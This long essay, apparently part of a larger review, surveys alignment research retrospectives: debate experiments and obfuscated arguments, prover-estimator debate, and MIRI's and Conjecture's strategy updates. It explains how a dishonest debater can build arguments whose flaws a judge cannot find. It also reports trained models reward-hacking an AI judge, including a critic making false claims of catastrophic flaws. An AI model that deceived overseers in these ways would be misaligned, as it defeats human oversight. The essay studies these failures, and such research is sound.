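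The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles. One asks whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. The debaters had to understand why the answer was right. The team had trouble with a puzzle about slinky toys because videos showed what happened, but nobody could find a convincing explanation of why.

Barnes and colleagues first planned to show debate transcripts to many online workers and compare their accuracy with baselines. But debates did not work reliably even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. The team therefore set a higher standard: judges should find the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. They wanted honesty to have a clear, systematic advantage, which they could check faster than a small statistical difference.

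They also said beforehand what would count as a negative result. Ideally it would be a crisp problem showing why debate could not work for some class of questions. Failing that, it would be a question and a dishonest strategy that reliably won debates about it.

### Closing the loopholes

Dishonest debaters soon found ways to win free-flowing debates. They dodged questions, pretended to misunderstand them and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their case. The team responded by making debaters state explicit claims and objections, one of which became the subject of the next round.

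This exposed a problem with ambiguous language. In one debate, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, "its displacement increases", so the water spills over. If "its" refers only to the remaining ice, the displacement does increase, but the water need not spill. If "its" refers to the ice and air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could switch meanings depending on which step the opponent attacked, and the honest debater had little room to explain the trick within the 250-character limit.

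The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater could question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made a statement, so the copy did not know how the debate had continued. In the example of the primes, the copy has to say whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. If the range includes 5, the dishonest debater has counted 5 twice, and if not, the range contains only one prime. Copying an AI model is easy, but with people the team had to improvise, for example by rewinding the debate when someone gave an unexpected answer.

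Barnes and Christiano list several other repairs:

| Problem | Change to the rules |
|---|---|
| Each claim is true, but together they mislead | Debaters can also argue about which answer the claims support |
| A debater keeps returning to the same question | Choosing the next topic costs a small part of the debater's score |
| A debater gains by overstating a probability | Scores depend on the accuracy of stated probabilities |
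| The truth of one claim depends on another | Debaters give probabilities that take earlier claims as true |

The change to scoring shows how a plausible rule can reward dishonesty. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so, while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the debater who gave the actual outcome a higher probability wins, the dishonest debater wins 98 times out of 100. Under a logarithmic rule, the dishonest debater gains about 0.02 points from each of those wins but loses 5.3 points in each of the two losses, so over 100 debates it gains about two points and loses nearly 11.

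### An argument whose flaw nobody can find

None of these repairs helped against arguments too large for the debaters to understand. The team had noticed the problem by early 2020, when Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She believed the distances must be equal if there was no friction, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe would squirt farther. She was fairly sure this was wrong but could not find the mistake. She could have told the judge about perpetual motion, but the judge would then have had to weigh two large arguments against each other, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

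By December, Barnes and Christiano had found that a dishonest debater could often create this situation deliberately. They called the result an obfuscated argument. It is long and contains a few false steps, but neither debater knows which steps are false. The honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

A version of their example from formal logic shows how this works. Suppose a debater has to defend a false statement, F. The debater tosses a coin, covers it before anyone can look, and makes two claims:

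1. The coin landed heads.
2. If the coin landed heads, F is true.

Together these imply F, so one of them must be false. If the coin landed tails, it is claim 1. If it landed heads, it is claim 2. (Logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.) Nobody knows which, so each claim has a 50% chance of being true. The debater can then defend each claim with two more, using new coins. This produces four claims, exactly one of which is false, so each has a 75% chance of being true. The pattern continues:

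| Rounds of splitting | Steps in the argument | Chance that a given step is true | Chance that F is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 0% |
| 5 | 32 | 96.9% | 0% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% | 0% |

After ten rounds, a judge who checks 50 steps at random has less than a 5% chance of finding the false one. A judge who treats the steps as independent and multiplies their probabilities will give F a 37% chance of being true, although F is certainly false. The steps are not independent, because the debater built the argument so that exactly one of them fails.

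Now suppose an honest debater offers an argument with 1,024 correct steps. A dishonest opponent can reply that each step has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong and that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge sees nearly the same dispute as before. Any step the judge checks will always be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

A judge would be suspicious of coin tosses in a debate about physics, so Barnes and Christiano's recipe instead uses claims that an honest debater might make. Each claim should probably be true if the dishonest answer is right, and have about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough repetitions, the dishonest debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the false answer.

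They also give an example from cryptography using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A standard test can show that the number is not prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below X and none above it. An honest debater who always knew which claim to attack could factor RSA-2048, which nobody knows how to do in a reasonable time. Barnes and Christiano did not expect this trick to succeed, because the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is much harder than checking the test. They were more worried about physics. As far as they could tell, for every physics question they were studying, someone could construct an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one.

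Their honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two examples had around 30 claims each with less than half the argument written out. Siding with the honest debater on the final points often required the judge to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

### Why the human experiments stopped

The obstacle greatly weakened debate's guarantees. Cross-examination had extended the theoretical guarantee beyond PSPACE, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that, with realistic debaters, a judge could trust an argument only if it was small enough to check for a single flaw or robust enough to hold despite a few. If the argument is that small, the debaters can simply write it out in full for a checker.

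Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such argument behind them. For example, a physicist may know from experience that an approach to a problem will work, without being able to justify this to a layperson step by step. Barnes and Christiano wanted either to identify a restricted class of arguments in which debaters could reliably find flaws, or to find ways of trusting what a model had learned from patterns in data. They thought machine-learning experiments or theory would suit these questions better than more debates between people.

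This explanation for the change of course is credible. A staff departure does not seem to have caused the change, since Barnes was still a researcher at OpenAI when she discussed debate on AXRP (2021) the following April. But the obstacle may not have been the only reason. The online judges were often inattentive, the physics questions sometimes had several reasonable interpretations, and human debaters could not be saved and copied. These problems would have slowed further experiments with people even without obfuscated arguments.

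The theoretical problem was not new either, since Geoffrey Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that perfect play might require more computation than the debaters had. Barnes and Christiano added that people can often exploit this in ordinary language, but the evidence for that is thinner. Their update does not give the judges' accuracy under the final rules, so readers cannot tell how far the team was from 90%. A reader asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the transcripts, and the answer was "not systematically", so a better physicist might have found some of them.

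There is a strong case that debate with limited debaters cannot handle every long argument, but the experiments did not establish how often this matters in practice. The update is unusually open about technical failures but leaves out the project's cost.

### Factored cognition and heuristic arguments

Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for methods that don't use debate. Factored cognition is the idea that people or models can answer a hard question by splitting it into parts, each simple enough to handle without seeing the rest. Debate and iterated amplification both assume something similar, that much of what a model knows has a supporting argument in which a person can follow each step. In iterated amplification, a model learns from answers that people produce by dividing a question among copies of the model. A reply under the update describes the equivalent of an obfuscated argument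 in amplification as a set of subquestions that includes some the model cannot answer. Someone looking only at the final answer may not notice this. The reply included a promise of a separate post on the problem, but a reader who later looked for it could not find it.

Ought, a non-profit whose staff had advised OpenAI's team, tested factored cognition by dividing questions among people who each saw only a part. It later switched to building Elicit, an AI research assistant. The switch alone is weak evidence against factored cognition, because an organisation can leave a method for something that looks more useful without having shown that the method fails.

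Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which took a more mathematical approach to explaining what models do. Its heuristic arguments resemble proofs but allow default assumptions, such as treating two quantities as unrelated until someone finds a connection. In 2025, David Matolcsi published a series of posts on obstacles to this programme. ARC was still pursuing it, so the posts are criticism of ongoing work rather than a postmortem.

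### Changing who has to find the mistake

One of the two main theoretical responses to the debate update is *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024). It designs rules under which an honest debater needs only a manageable amount of computation, even against an opponent with exponentially more, but the debaters must write out a complete argument that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from June 2024, explains that this can be impractical because an argument that is short in a form an AI system can follow may become far too long when every step has to make sense to a person.

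*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting an argument into parts but gives the debaters different jobs. The prover, Alice, answers the question and divides her argument into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then chooses one subclaim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low.

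Each round's score depends on the gap between Bob's earlier probability for a claim and the probability implied by his estimates for its parts. If Alice correctly predicted the direction of the gap, she gains in proportion to its size and Bob loses the same amount. In the last round, a human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an honest Alice who eventually catches Bob in a lie can make up for her earlier losses.

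Under the old rules, Bob had to find the false step in the coin argument. Now he can say that exactly one of the two claims is false, with a 50% chance for each. This agrees with his earlier estimate that F is false. Alice does not know how the coin landed, so she cannot tell whether 50% is too high or too low for either claim, and on average she gains nothing by guessing.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest Alice can guarantee herself a minimum reward against any Bob. They also proved that for every dishonest Alice there is a Bob with comparable computing power who can keep her average reward low. The guarantee concerns averages over many questions, so the judge may still get some questions wrong.

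The proof does not give a practical way to find this Bob. It constructs him through a series of corrections. Each correction requires the true answers, which could take exponentially long to compute. Training would have to find a similar strategy by other means. The bound on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 512 with three subclaims and more than a billion with ten.

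### The price of a stable argument

The most important assumption is stability. Suppose each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors depend on one another.

For example, suppose three pieces of evidence support a conclusion, and any two would be enough. The conclusion fails only if at least two of them fail, so ρ is 1.5. If each has a 10% chance of failing, the conclusion has at most a 15% chance of failing. If the conclusion instead needs all three, ρ is 3 and its chance of failing can be as high as 30%.

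Stability also determines how much training the method needs. If Bob chose subclaims at random under the old rules, the number of debates needed to catch one flaw would grow as q^d, where d is the number of rounds. With prover-estimator debate, the number needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ^d. With three subclaims and ten rounds, and ignoring constant factors, that is 59,049 debates under the old rules and about 58 with prover-estimator debate for the more stable argument. If all three pieces of evidence are necessary, the two figures are the same.

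The coin argument and ordinary mathematical proofs are both unstable because every step has to hold. Bob can defeat either by giving each step a small chance of being wrong. The protocol therefore rejects some true conclusions, though it should still not reward false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety. They suggest that debaters might give mathematical claims to a proof-checking program and reserve this kind of debate for claims that depend on several pieces of uncertain evidence.

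The honest prover must also know the answers to all the subclaims, and the final human judgments must be reliable. Alice and Bob need similar knowledge, because a much stronger Alice might make arguments that Bob could not assess. In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 summary, *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a reader asked what would happen if people consistently rated unpleasant claims as improbable. Irving agreed that systematic bias was a big issue. Such bias could make the judgments wrong even if the debate worked perfectly.

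In a footnote to their July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclose that an earlier version had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three new co-authors found and fixed the error. The footnote is a good example of correcting a claim where it appeared, and the error is a reason not to treat an obstacle as solved as soon as someone posts a proof.

Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of the obstacle. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, she said the protocol did not solve the examples from 2020. She had wanted to distinguish honest arguments from dishonest ones that look the same. Rejecting everything that might be obfuscated is safe, but it also rejects the honest arguments she wanted to keep. Irving agreed, and he and Brown-Cohen had already said they had not settled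 whether most questions have stable arguments.

She also became less certain about her evidence. She thought it plausible that her general recipe for obfuscated arguments would fail under fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have used the wrong tactics, and could perhaps have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence. She made these comments more than four years after the update, and they identify a weakness in the execution that the original account did not discuss.

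### Training AI debaters

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train language models with the prover-estimator rules on questions about long reading passages. They report that the agents settled into uninformative strategies or exploited weaknesses in the estimator. They attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn through training, and argue that the experiments' small scale was not the only cause.

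Guan and Hou's experiment is too limited to show this. Both debaters began as copies of a model with about one billion parameters, which may have been unable to divide an argument sensibly. They also trained the estimator to match answers from a stronger model, whereas in the theory the estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The result is inconclusive about the protocol, but it shows that a proof about ideal players doesn't guarantee that real models will learn to play well.

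A simpler form of debate has produced more encouraging results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which one model solved a mathematics problem, another criticised the solution, and a third judged it. Without the critic, the solver learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose briefly before falling. Accuracy peaked higher with the critic and stayed at that level. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the best accuracy from training with the judge alone and the best from training with the correct answers.

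The critic also learned to fool the judge by writing in capitals and claiming that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. Accuracy collapsed in preliminary experiments that did not limit the length of the critic's visible criticism. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that the limit might also prevent useful criticism. They tested only competition mathematics, where they could check the answers, and not the less clear-cut tasks where people would most need debate.

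Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate did better than having a single model argue its case, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. A judge that gains from debate on such tasks could still accept a flawed argument if neither debater can find the flaw.

Irving said in 2025 that the experiments since the original update had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. He hoped to run more studies with people and to build datasets that test for the problem directly. Barnes recommended using well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and requiring them to reach the right answer very reliably. That is close to the standard her team had set in 2019.

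## Strategy updates from whole organisations: MIRI and Conjecture

In December 2020, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced that its main line of research had largely failed, but told readers almost nothing about what it had tried. Barnes and Christiano, writing the same month, described the flaw in debate precisely enough for outside researchers to work on it. MIRI is a non-profit in Berkeley that turned to the alignment problem around 2003, more than a decade before anyone called it that. It made the announcement in a year-end update that also covered the budget, the pandemic and a possible move out of the area.

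Strategy updates report on a whole organisation, largely for people who might fund or join it. MIRI has published them for years, so readers can compare what it expected of a project with what it later said about that project.

### The research directions of 2017

MIRI's established research, called agent foundations, was mathematical. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), an outside guide for donors, described it as an attempt to find the correct way of thinking about agents by identifying where current models of them fail. One research question was how a system can reason about a world that is larger than itself and contains it. MIRI (2017) announced that it would continue this work and start exploring new directions.

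*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) outlined those directions. The ideas came from MIRI's then executive director Nate Soares, its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Benya Fallenstein. Developers train nearly all modern AI by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in many small steps until its outputs improve. The resulting networks work, but nobody designed their inner workings and few people can follow them. MIRI wanted a different foundation, as broadly applicable as gradient descent but transparent from the start. It did not expect to match ordinary machine learning on speed or cost. It was also looking for parts of thinking that it could make transparent, and building software to experiment with alignment problems. The team wrote much of its code in Haskell, a functional programming language.

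The purpose of this was "deconfusion", which Soares explained as becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. For example, at ten he was as confused about infinity as the best mathematicians of 1700, but at 20 he no longer was, because he had learned the coherent concepts that later mathematicians worked out.

Deconfusion is a reasonable aim for basic research, but progress on it is hard to measure. Soares acknowledged that, for now, outsiders would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations. He mentioned one definite result, a solution to the original version of a problem on MIRI's old agenda, and said a paper on it would be out soon, "Or, at least, eventually." He set no milestones, but reported that nobody at MIRI expected the research to die soon and that some hoped it might lead to a way to attack every basic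 alignment problem.

### The case for secrecy

Soares also announced that most of MIRI's research would be nondisclosed by default. MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety.

One reason was that a good theory of how to aim AI systems might also help people build more powerful ones. Soares compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, so the user knows how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so a safety researcher could publish it without worry. Probability theory can't classify cat photos by itself, but it was central to the discovery of the machine learning that can. MIRI couldn't tell in advance which its insights would resemble.

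This argument holds even if most of the insights are harmless, because MIRI could publish a withheld result later but could not take back a published one. But Soares noted that the longer MIRI waited, the less time others would have to build on a result, and the more likely they were to duplicate the work.

Secrecy was also meant to help the researchers think. Soares wrote that he and others flinched away from ideas whose risks they had not yet considered. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely. Secrecy let them have an idea first and assess its dangers afterwards. It also saved them the work of explaining half-formed thoughts, which Soares compared to Michael Faraday's notebooks. Most scientists could safely ignore the notebooks until James Clerk Maxwell condensed them into a few equations.

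Soares expected the policy to make it harder to find and assess recruits, get outside feedback, help other researchers and raise money. He thought it would still speed up the research overall. He did not list the possibility that the research would fail and nobody outside would be able to learn from it.

Donors continued to fund MIRI despite its secrecy. The fundraiser that MIRI (2018) opened four days later raised $946,981 from 345 donors, well above its first target of $500,000 but below its second of $1.2 million.

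### December 2019 and December 2020

A year later, MIRI (2019) asked donors for $1 million to keep growing. It had added eight research staff in two years, and a ninth would soon bring the team to 20. Soares reported that he felt less confused each week than the week before. For example, he had noticed that order theory, the mathematics of rankings, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He also said he was disappointed, because he had expected exciting results sooner and had spent much of the time strengthening his own frameworks.

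Twelve months after that, MIRI (2020) quoted Soares as saying that the project had "largely failed".

| | December 2019 | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | "slower than expected", with "a sense of steady progress" | "limited progress" |
| Outlook | Exciting results "reasonably soon" | Too little hope to keep the main effort there |
| Research staff | About ten more by the end of 2021 | Some leave, others change projects |
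| Fundraising | Appeal for $1 million | No appeal until plans are firmer |

Another year without a breakthrough seems too weak a reason, on its own, for the loss of confidence in the 2020 update, although it is the obvious one because the update does not mention a failed experiment or an impossibility proof. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Soares had thought in 2019 that the programme had a 70% chance of being on the right track, and that if it was, it had an even chance of producing an exciting result within a year. A year without one would lower the 70% only to 54%. To bring it below 20%, he would have had to be about 90% sure that a programme on the right track would produce such a result within the year. That confidence would be hard to reconcile with his remark in 2019 that years often pass between sizeable results in this kind of research.

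During the pandemic, many MIRI researchers lived and worked together in rural areas, and they reported shorter feedback cycles and more experiments on the questions that mattered most to their plans. MIRI said the biggest resulting change of course was its retreat from the 2017 directions, so the researchers may have seen discouraging evidence that they kept private.

Soares also judged progress by a different standard each year. In 2019 he compared his understanding with what it had been the week before, while in 2020 he compared the pace of the work with the time left before someone builds AI as capable as people. Progress can be steady and still far too slow, so both reports may have been sincere. But donors in 2019 read only that the pace was slower than MIRI had hoped, not whether it was fast enough to matter.

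### Three possible causes and a deadline

Soares said the project had largely failed, meaning only that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's implementation, the inherent difficulty of the domain or flaws in the underlying theory.

The right response depends on the diagnosis. If the team had implemented a good theory badly, someone should try again. If the subject was very hard, more time or more people might be enough. If the theory was wrong, anyone with a similar idea should know before starting. By MIRI's own account, the result was inconclusive, since Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory and a few staff stayed on to try to rescue the work.

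A team can reasonably stop a project without diagnosing what went wrong if the work would be finished too late to matter. Suppose a sound theory needs another 25 years of work and dangerous AI is 15 years away. The theory will come too late, so the same people would be better employed on a new project with a 5% chance of success within ten years. Soares said that if work is going slowly enough, the field should give up and move to something that might still be ready in time.

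Testing this reasoning requires an estimate of the time needed and another of the time available, and the 2020 update includes neither. (In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers three years later, the median forecast for human-level AI was nine years and the mean was 14.6.) The argument is also strongest when there is a better alternative, but MIRI had not chosen a replacement and was still pessimistic about most other proposals in the field. It was giving up a project it doubted for a search that might find nothing. That is defensible if the project's chances had become very small, but only MIRI was in a position to judge whether they had.

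### What outsiders could not check

Readers of Redwood's paper could check its claims against the published measurements. MIRI's 2017 programme left readers with no code or list of experiments, so they could not tell which of Soares's three explanations was most likely. They also did not know how many people had worked on it. MIRI spent about $6 million in total in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, so the programme cost at most about $13.7 million over those two years. It was MIRI's largest focus, but MIRI ran many other research projects alongside it.

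Some of this silence followed from the policy. If the theory might still work, MIRI still had reason to worry about helping people build more powerful AI. But it could have given a headcount, a rough cost, or the explanation the team favoured without revealing any technical ideas. A group that now wants to replace gradient descent with something more transparent has to start without knowing where MIRI got stuck.

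MIRI's public account became shorter over time. The full version of the update opens with the pandemic and "limited progress", while the summary MIRI posted on LessWrong has "largely failed" in its first sentence. But the summary cuts off Soares's statement before the three causes and the deadline, and MIRI made the same cut when it quoted him again in 2024. In the timeline on its website, MIRI describes 2020 much more gently, writing that progress was slow both at MIRI and across the field, though it concedes on the same page that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

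A MIRI employee was blunter in the EA Forum comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser. Giving a personal opinion, the employee wrote that an ambitious research push involving many people had been the right bet but had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so it may have been a later project than the one Soares gave up on.

### From research to a campaign for a halt

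Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, wrote the organisation's next full account of its strategy in January 2024. He said that in 2021 and 2022, MIRI had looked for better plans while supporting agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. He did not report how the rescue attempt had gone. In 2023, MIRI turned to policy and public communication. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. MIRI would continue its research, but probably as a lower priority.

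Bourgon's two reasons were that MIRI had lost more of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and that the public had been more receptive than MIRI expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for a worldwide moratorium was the most-read page on TIME's website for a week. At a US Senate forum that Bourgon attended, the majority leader opened by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but he thought every other plan he knew was even less likely to.

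This reversed a judgement from 2018, when Soares had written that MIRI was not trying to influence anyone and that its comparative advantage lay in research. Bourgon cites changes in the world to explain why outreach had become more valuable, but he gives less reason to think MIRI would be good at it. According to a footnote in his post, one colleague accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was still MIRI's greater strength, and wanted more technical work that could support regulators, such as work on safety standards. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research.

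Later that year, MIRI (2024) said its objective was to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. In a comment on MIRI's June 2024 newsletter, a reader asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would not fund research on the problems the pause was meant to leave time for. Someone replied that MIRI still sponsored some of this research.

By December 2025, MIRI worked mainly on communications and governance, with "a small amount" of in-house alignment work (MIRI, 2025). Its communications team of about seven had spent much of the year on Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its governance team had drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence. For 2026, MIRI planned to help other people warn their own audiences and to give politicians concrete steps towards a halt. It seems to have kept to this plan.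 In autumn 2026, the newest items on its list of updates included a memo on China's willingness to discuss AI governance, a news channel called AI StopWatch and a workshop on technical governance, but no alignment research.

### Conjecture after eight months

Conjecture assessed itself much sooner. The company started in March 2022 with three founders and five employees, and by November Leahy and colleagues had concluded that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. They judged each project by whether it had noticeably reduced the chance of catastrophe.

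The interpretability team had studied why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It proposed describing networks using polytopes, flat-sided regions in the space of activations, and found that these mixed unrelated things less than neurons did. Leahy and colleagues thought the idea was new but could not say how anyone should use it. They thought the clearest sign of progress in interpretability was being able to do something concrete that had been impossible before, and by that test they judged the practical value of polytopes negligible. Google DeepMind's team adopted much the same test for its own work about three years later.

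Conjecture spent months on what was mainly a single piece of writing, *Simulators*, a long post on how to think about models like GPT. The post was popular, but experienced researchers who already had their own intuitions about such models did not find it helpful. The company's philosophical work mostly pointed to the hard problem without making progress on it. Refine, its incubator, gave five people a better grasp of the field but did not produce the radically different research agendas it was set up to find. Conjecture also published a binding policy on dangerous information, hoping others would copy it. As far as Conjecture knew, one organisation had privately adopted something similar and none had done so publicly.

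Few groups distinguish output they like from progress on the problem as plainly as Conjecture does. But Leahy and colleagues used a standard so high that almost any alignment group would fail it after eight months, so it does little to help readers decide which of these projects deserved a second year. The passages about particular mistakes are more useful. The team polished its polytope paper for too long, partly from fear of embarrassment. It also spent a few months making its research easy for funders to understand, which slowed the work and raised less money than the team had hoped.

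MIRI and Conjecture both found that explaining early research to outsiders takes a lot of time, but they responded in nearly opposite ways. MIRI chose to explain less of it, while Conjecture decided to publish more, faster and in rougher form, and to withhold only what its policy classed as dangerous. Conjecture's experience supports Soares's complaint about the burden of exposition, but it also suggests that publishing rougher work could reduce that burden while still sharing research with others.

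Conjecture made other changes because it was short of money. It narrowed its research to one unifying agenda and set up a product arm, Lemma Labs, to test demonstrations with outside users. It promised not to push beyond the state of the art to make these demonstrations. It wished it had approached venture capitalists and started on products sooner.

Ben Pace, a commenter, was glad that Conjecture distinguished between shipping things it liked and making progress. He said it had done better than he expected, at about the 88th percentile of the outcomes he had imagined. But he worried about its products, because he guessed that making them clearly profitable might take three to five years of concentrated effort, which could destroy the company's focus on alignment. He also thought Conjecture had made everyone too comfortable in trying to get AI developers and safety researchers to cooperate.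 In his view, it should not trade away its freedom to tell others if it suspected they were endangering the world.

Neel Nanda disagreed with Pace about this as a general approach, though he could not comment on Conjecture's efforts. He thought complete frankness could prevent cooperation that would benefit everyone, and that at least some people should work on finding common ground. He agreed that Conjecture's research had not got at the core of alignment, and he praised its candour. He also strongly supported faster publication. He wrote that academics have a reason to hide partial results because a rival who publishes first can damage their careers, but that an organisation like Conjecture is mostly free of that pressure.

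Alex Flint, a third commenter, asked how the team would choose subjects for two-week research sprints, since people who had made real progress on alignment seemed to have done so by thinking about the problem for a long time. This may be the hardest question for the new approach. A team working in short cycles can quickly discover that an idea is bad, but it may also drop a good idea before it has produced anything.

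### What donors and recruits read

The timing of these updates tends to depend more on fundraising and hiring than on the research. MIRI described its 2017 directions shortly before opening a fundraiser, and ended with a case for joining the team. Conjecture's retrospective ends by advertising more than nine jobs. Donors and applicants need to know about plans, budgets and new colleagues, and the updates cover these well. It is much harder to find out what each past project cost and how it turned out.

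In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for this, including rough descriptions of even the projects too dangerous to explain. The employee answered that secrecy was not the main reason for the gap. MIRI wanted to try many unusual things without exhaustively justifying each one, so it appealed to donors willing to back a team that worked this way. The employee added that donors who wanted a specific product should give MIRI less. The reader replied that other organisations also change direction often and still have to tell donors which projects failed and what they cost.

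MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) shows that the organisation can write a precise retrospective. MIRI raised $3.4 million, or 57% of its $6 million target, including $1.6 million in matching funds. It counted about 350 donors, 195 of them new, and separated what arrived before 25 December from what came later. Two further gifts, of $10 million and $2.9 million, then helped roughly triple its reserves. Donations are easier to count than progress in reducing confusion, but MIRI could also have counted the people and months it spent on the 2017 programme.

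Pressure to please donors may be one reason for such gaps. MIRI published its frankest update in a year when it held no fundraiser, after receiving about $6.4 million from Open Philanthropy and others. It said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. But this is a single case, and Conjecture was at least as harsh on itself while it was hiring. A young company that wants people with high standards may gain from admitting its mistakes. Redwood was also competing for recruits in 2022, but by Shlegeris's account this discouraged it from admitting mistakes.

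### A plan that nobody owned

*Have we already lost?* (April 2026) is a retrospective in three LessWrong posts. Its author wrote it very quickly during a writing residency, and not on behalf of any organisation. The first post sets out "the plan" for surviving advanced AI, as the author understood it in mid-2024.

The plan had three steps. AI companies would first commit to pausing if tests showed that their models had become dangerous, which would buy time. Researchers would then build AI systems that could do useful research, and find ways to keep them safe. These methods only had to work on systems good enough to double or triple the pace of research. Finally, people would use this AI labour to solve the remaining technical and political problems. According to the author, the last step received the least thought, and many people hoped to improvise it.

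The plan assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, but that companies might accept conditions. It also assumed that people could not solve alignment in time without AI's help, that fairly weak systems could provide that help, and that researchers could specify the problems clearly enough to hand them over. So the community invested heavily in Anthropic, in tests for dangerous abilities, in practical safety methods for current models, and in subjects such as mechanistic interpretability that AI might later speed up. The author thinks people largely did what the plan required.

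The second part of *Have we already lost?* explains what went wrong. Other companies' safety commitments were weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic later loosened its own. The author, who helped write the original proposal for such commitments, admits to having been naive about them. AI advanced quickly, and a US administration that openly opposed AI safety took office. Ambitious technical programmes, including interpretability and the Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments, had not succeeded in any major way. The author also believes that safety researchers had become so concentrated at Anthropic that the community hardly existed independently. One commenter called this an exaggeration, since many other safety organisations exist. Another replied that technical work outside the big companies is at least much harder, because the most worrying behaviour often does not appear in small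 models.

The list combines different kinds of failure. An election result isn't evidence about a research method, and slow progress on heuristic arguments could mean the idea is wrong or just unfinished. The author also had to reconstruct the plan from memory. One reader thought it had never belonged to the whole field and called it "the Constellation Plan", after the shared office that Redwood used to run. If people disagree about whose plan it was, nobody can look up its original targets, add up what it cost or ask who should have stopped it.

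MIRI had rejected the plan's first assumption by 2024, when it set out to convince governments to halt AI development. The weakness of voluntary commitments supports MIRI's doubts about relying on the companies, but it does not show that a halt was ever achievable. A hostile administration makes both approaches harder. *Have we already lost?* nevertheless concludes that we have not, and its third part gives reasons for optimism. One is that improvised safety methods for current models have worked better than the author expected in 2024.

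## Closing reports from small projects and independent researchers

MIRI's donors had to ask what its failed projects had cost, but people who run very small projects often volunteer the figure, perhaps because much of the money was their own. In 2026, Ronak Mehta published a postmortem of Coordinal Research, a startup he had worked on for about 18 months. He listed the main sums he had raised and spent, the months when two co-founders left, and the reason for the last refusal, in April. Reports like his contain less evidence about research ideas, because the money or the founder's energy usually ran out before anyone had tested them properly.

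### Coordinal

Mehta wanted to automate AI safety research. A researcher would type a request, for example to repeat a published experiment with one change. The system would write the code, run the experiment and return a report with a record of its steps. Mehta expected AI to speed up research whatever he did, and wanted safety research to benefit early.

Mehta teamed up with Jacques Thibodeau, another alignment researcher, in early 2025. They spent much of the next few months applying for grants, with almost no success. An investor then put in $125,000 in exchange for future shares. Mehta and Thibodeau parted in October, and Mehta's next co-founder stayed from November to late January.

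The first warning came early in 2025, when people at a conference liked the prototype but weren't amazed by it. One funder advised Mehta to improve the interface. He began building a web application, which needed a separate computing set-up for each project, and the work kept growing. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Code, a program that writes and runs code on request, and it soon made one of his early systems redundant.

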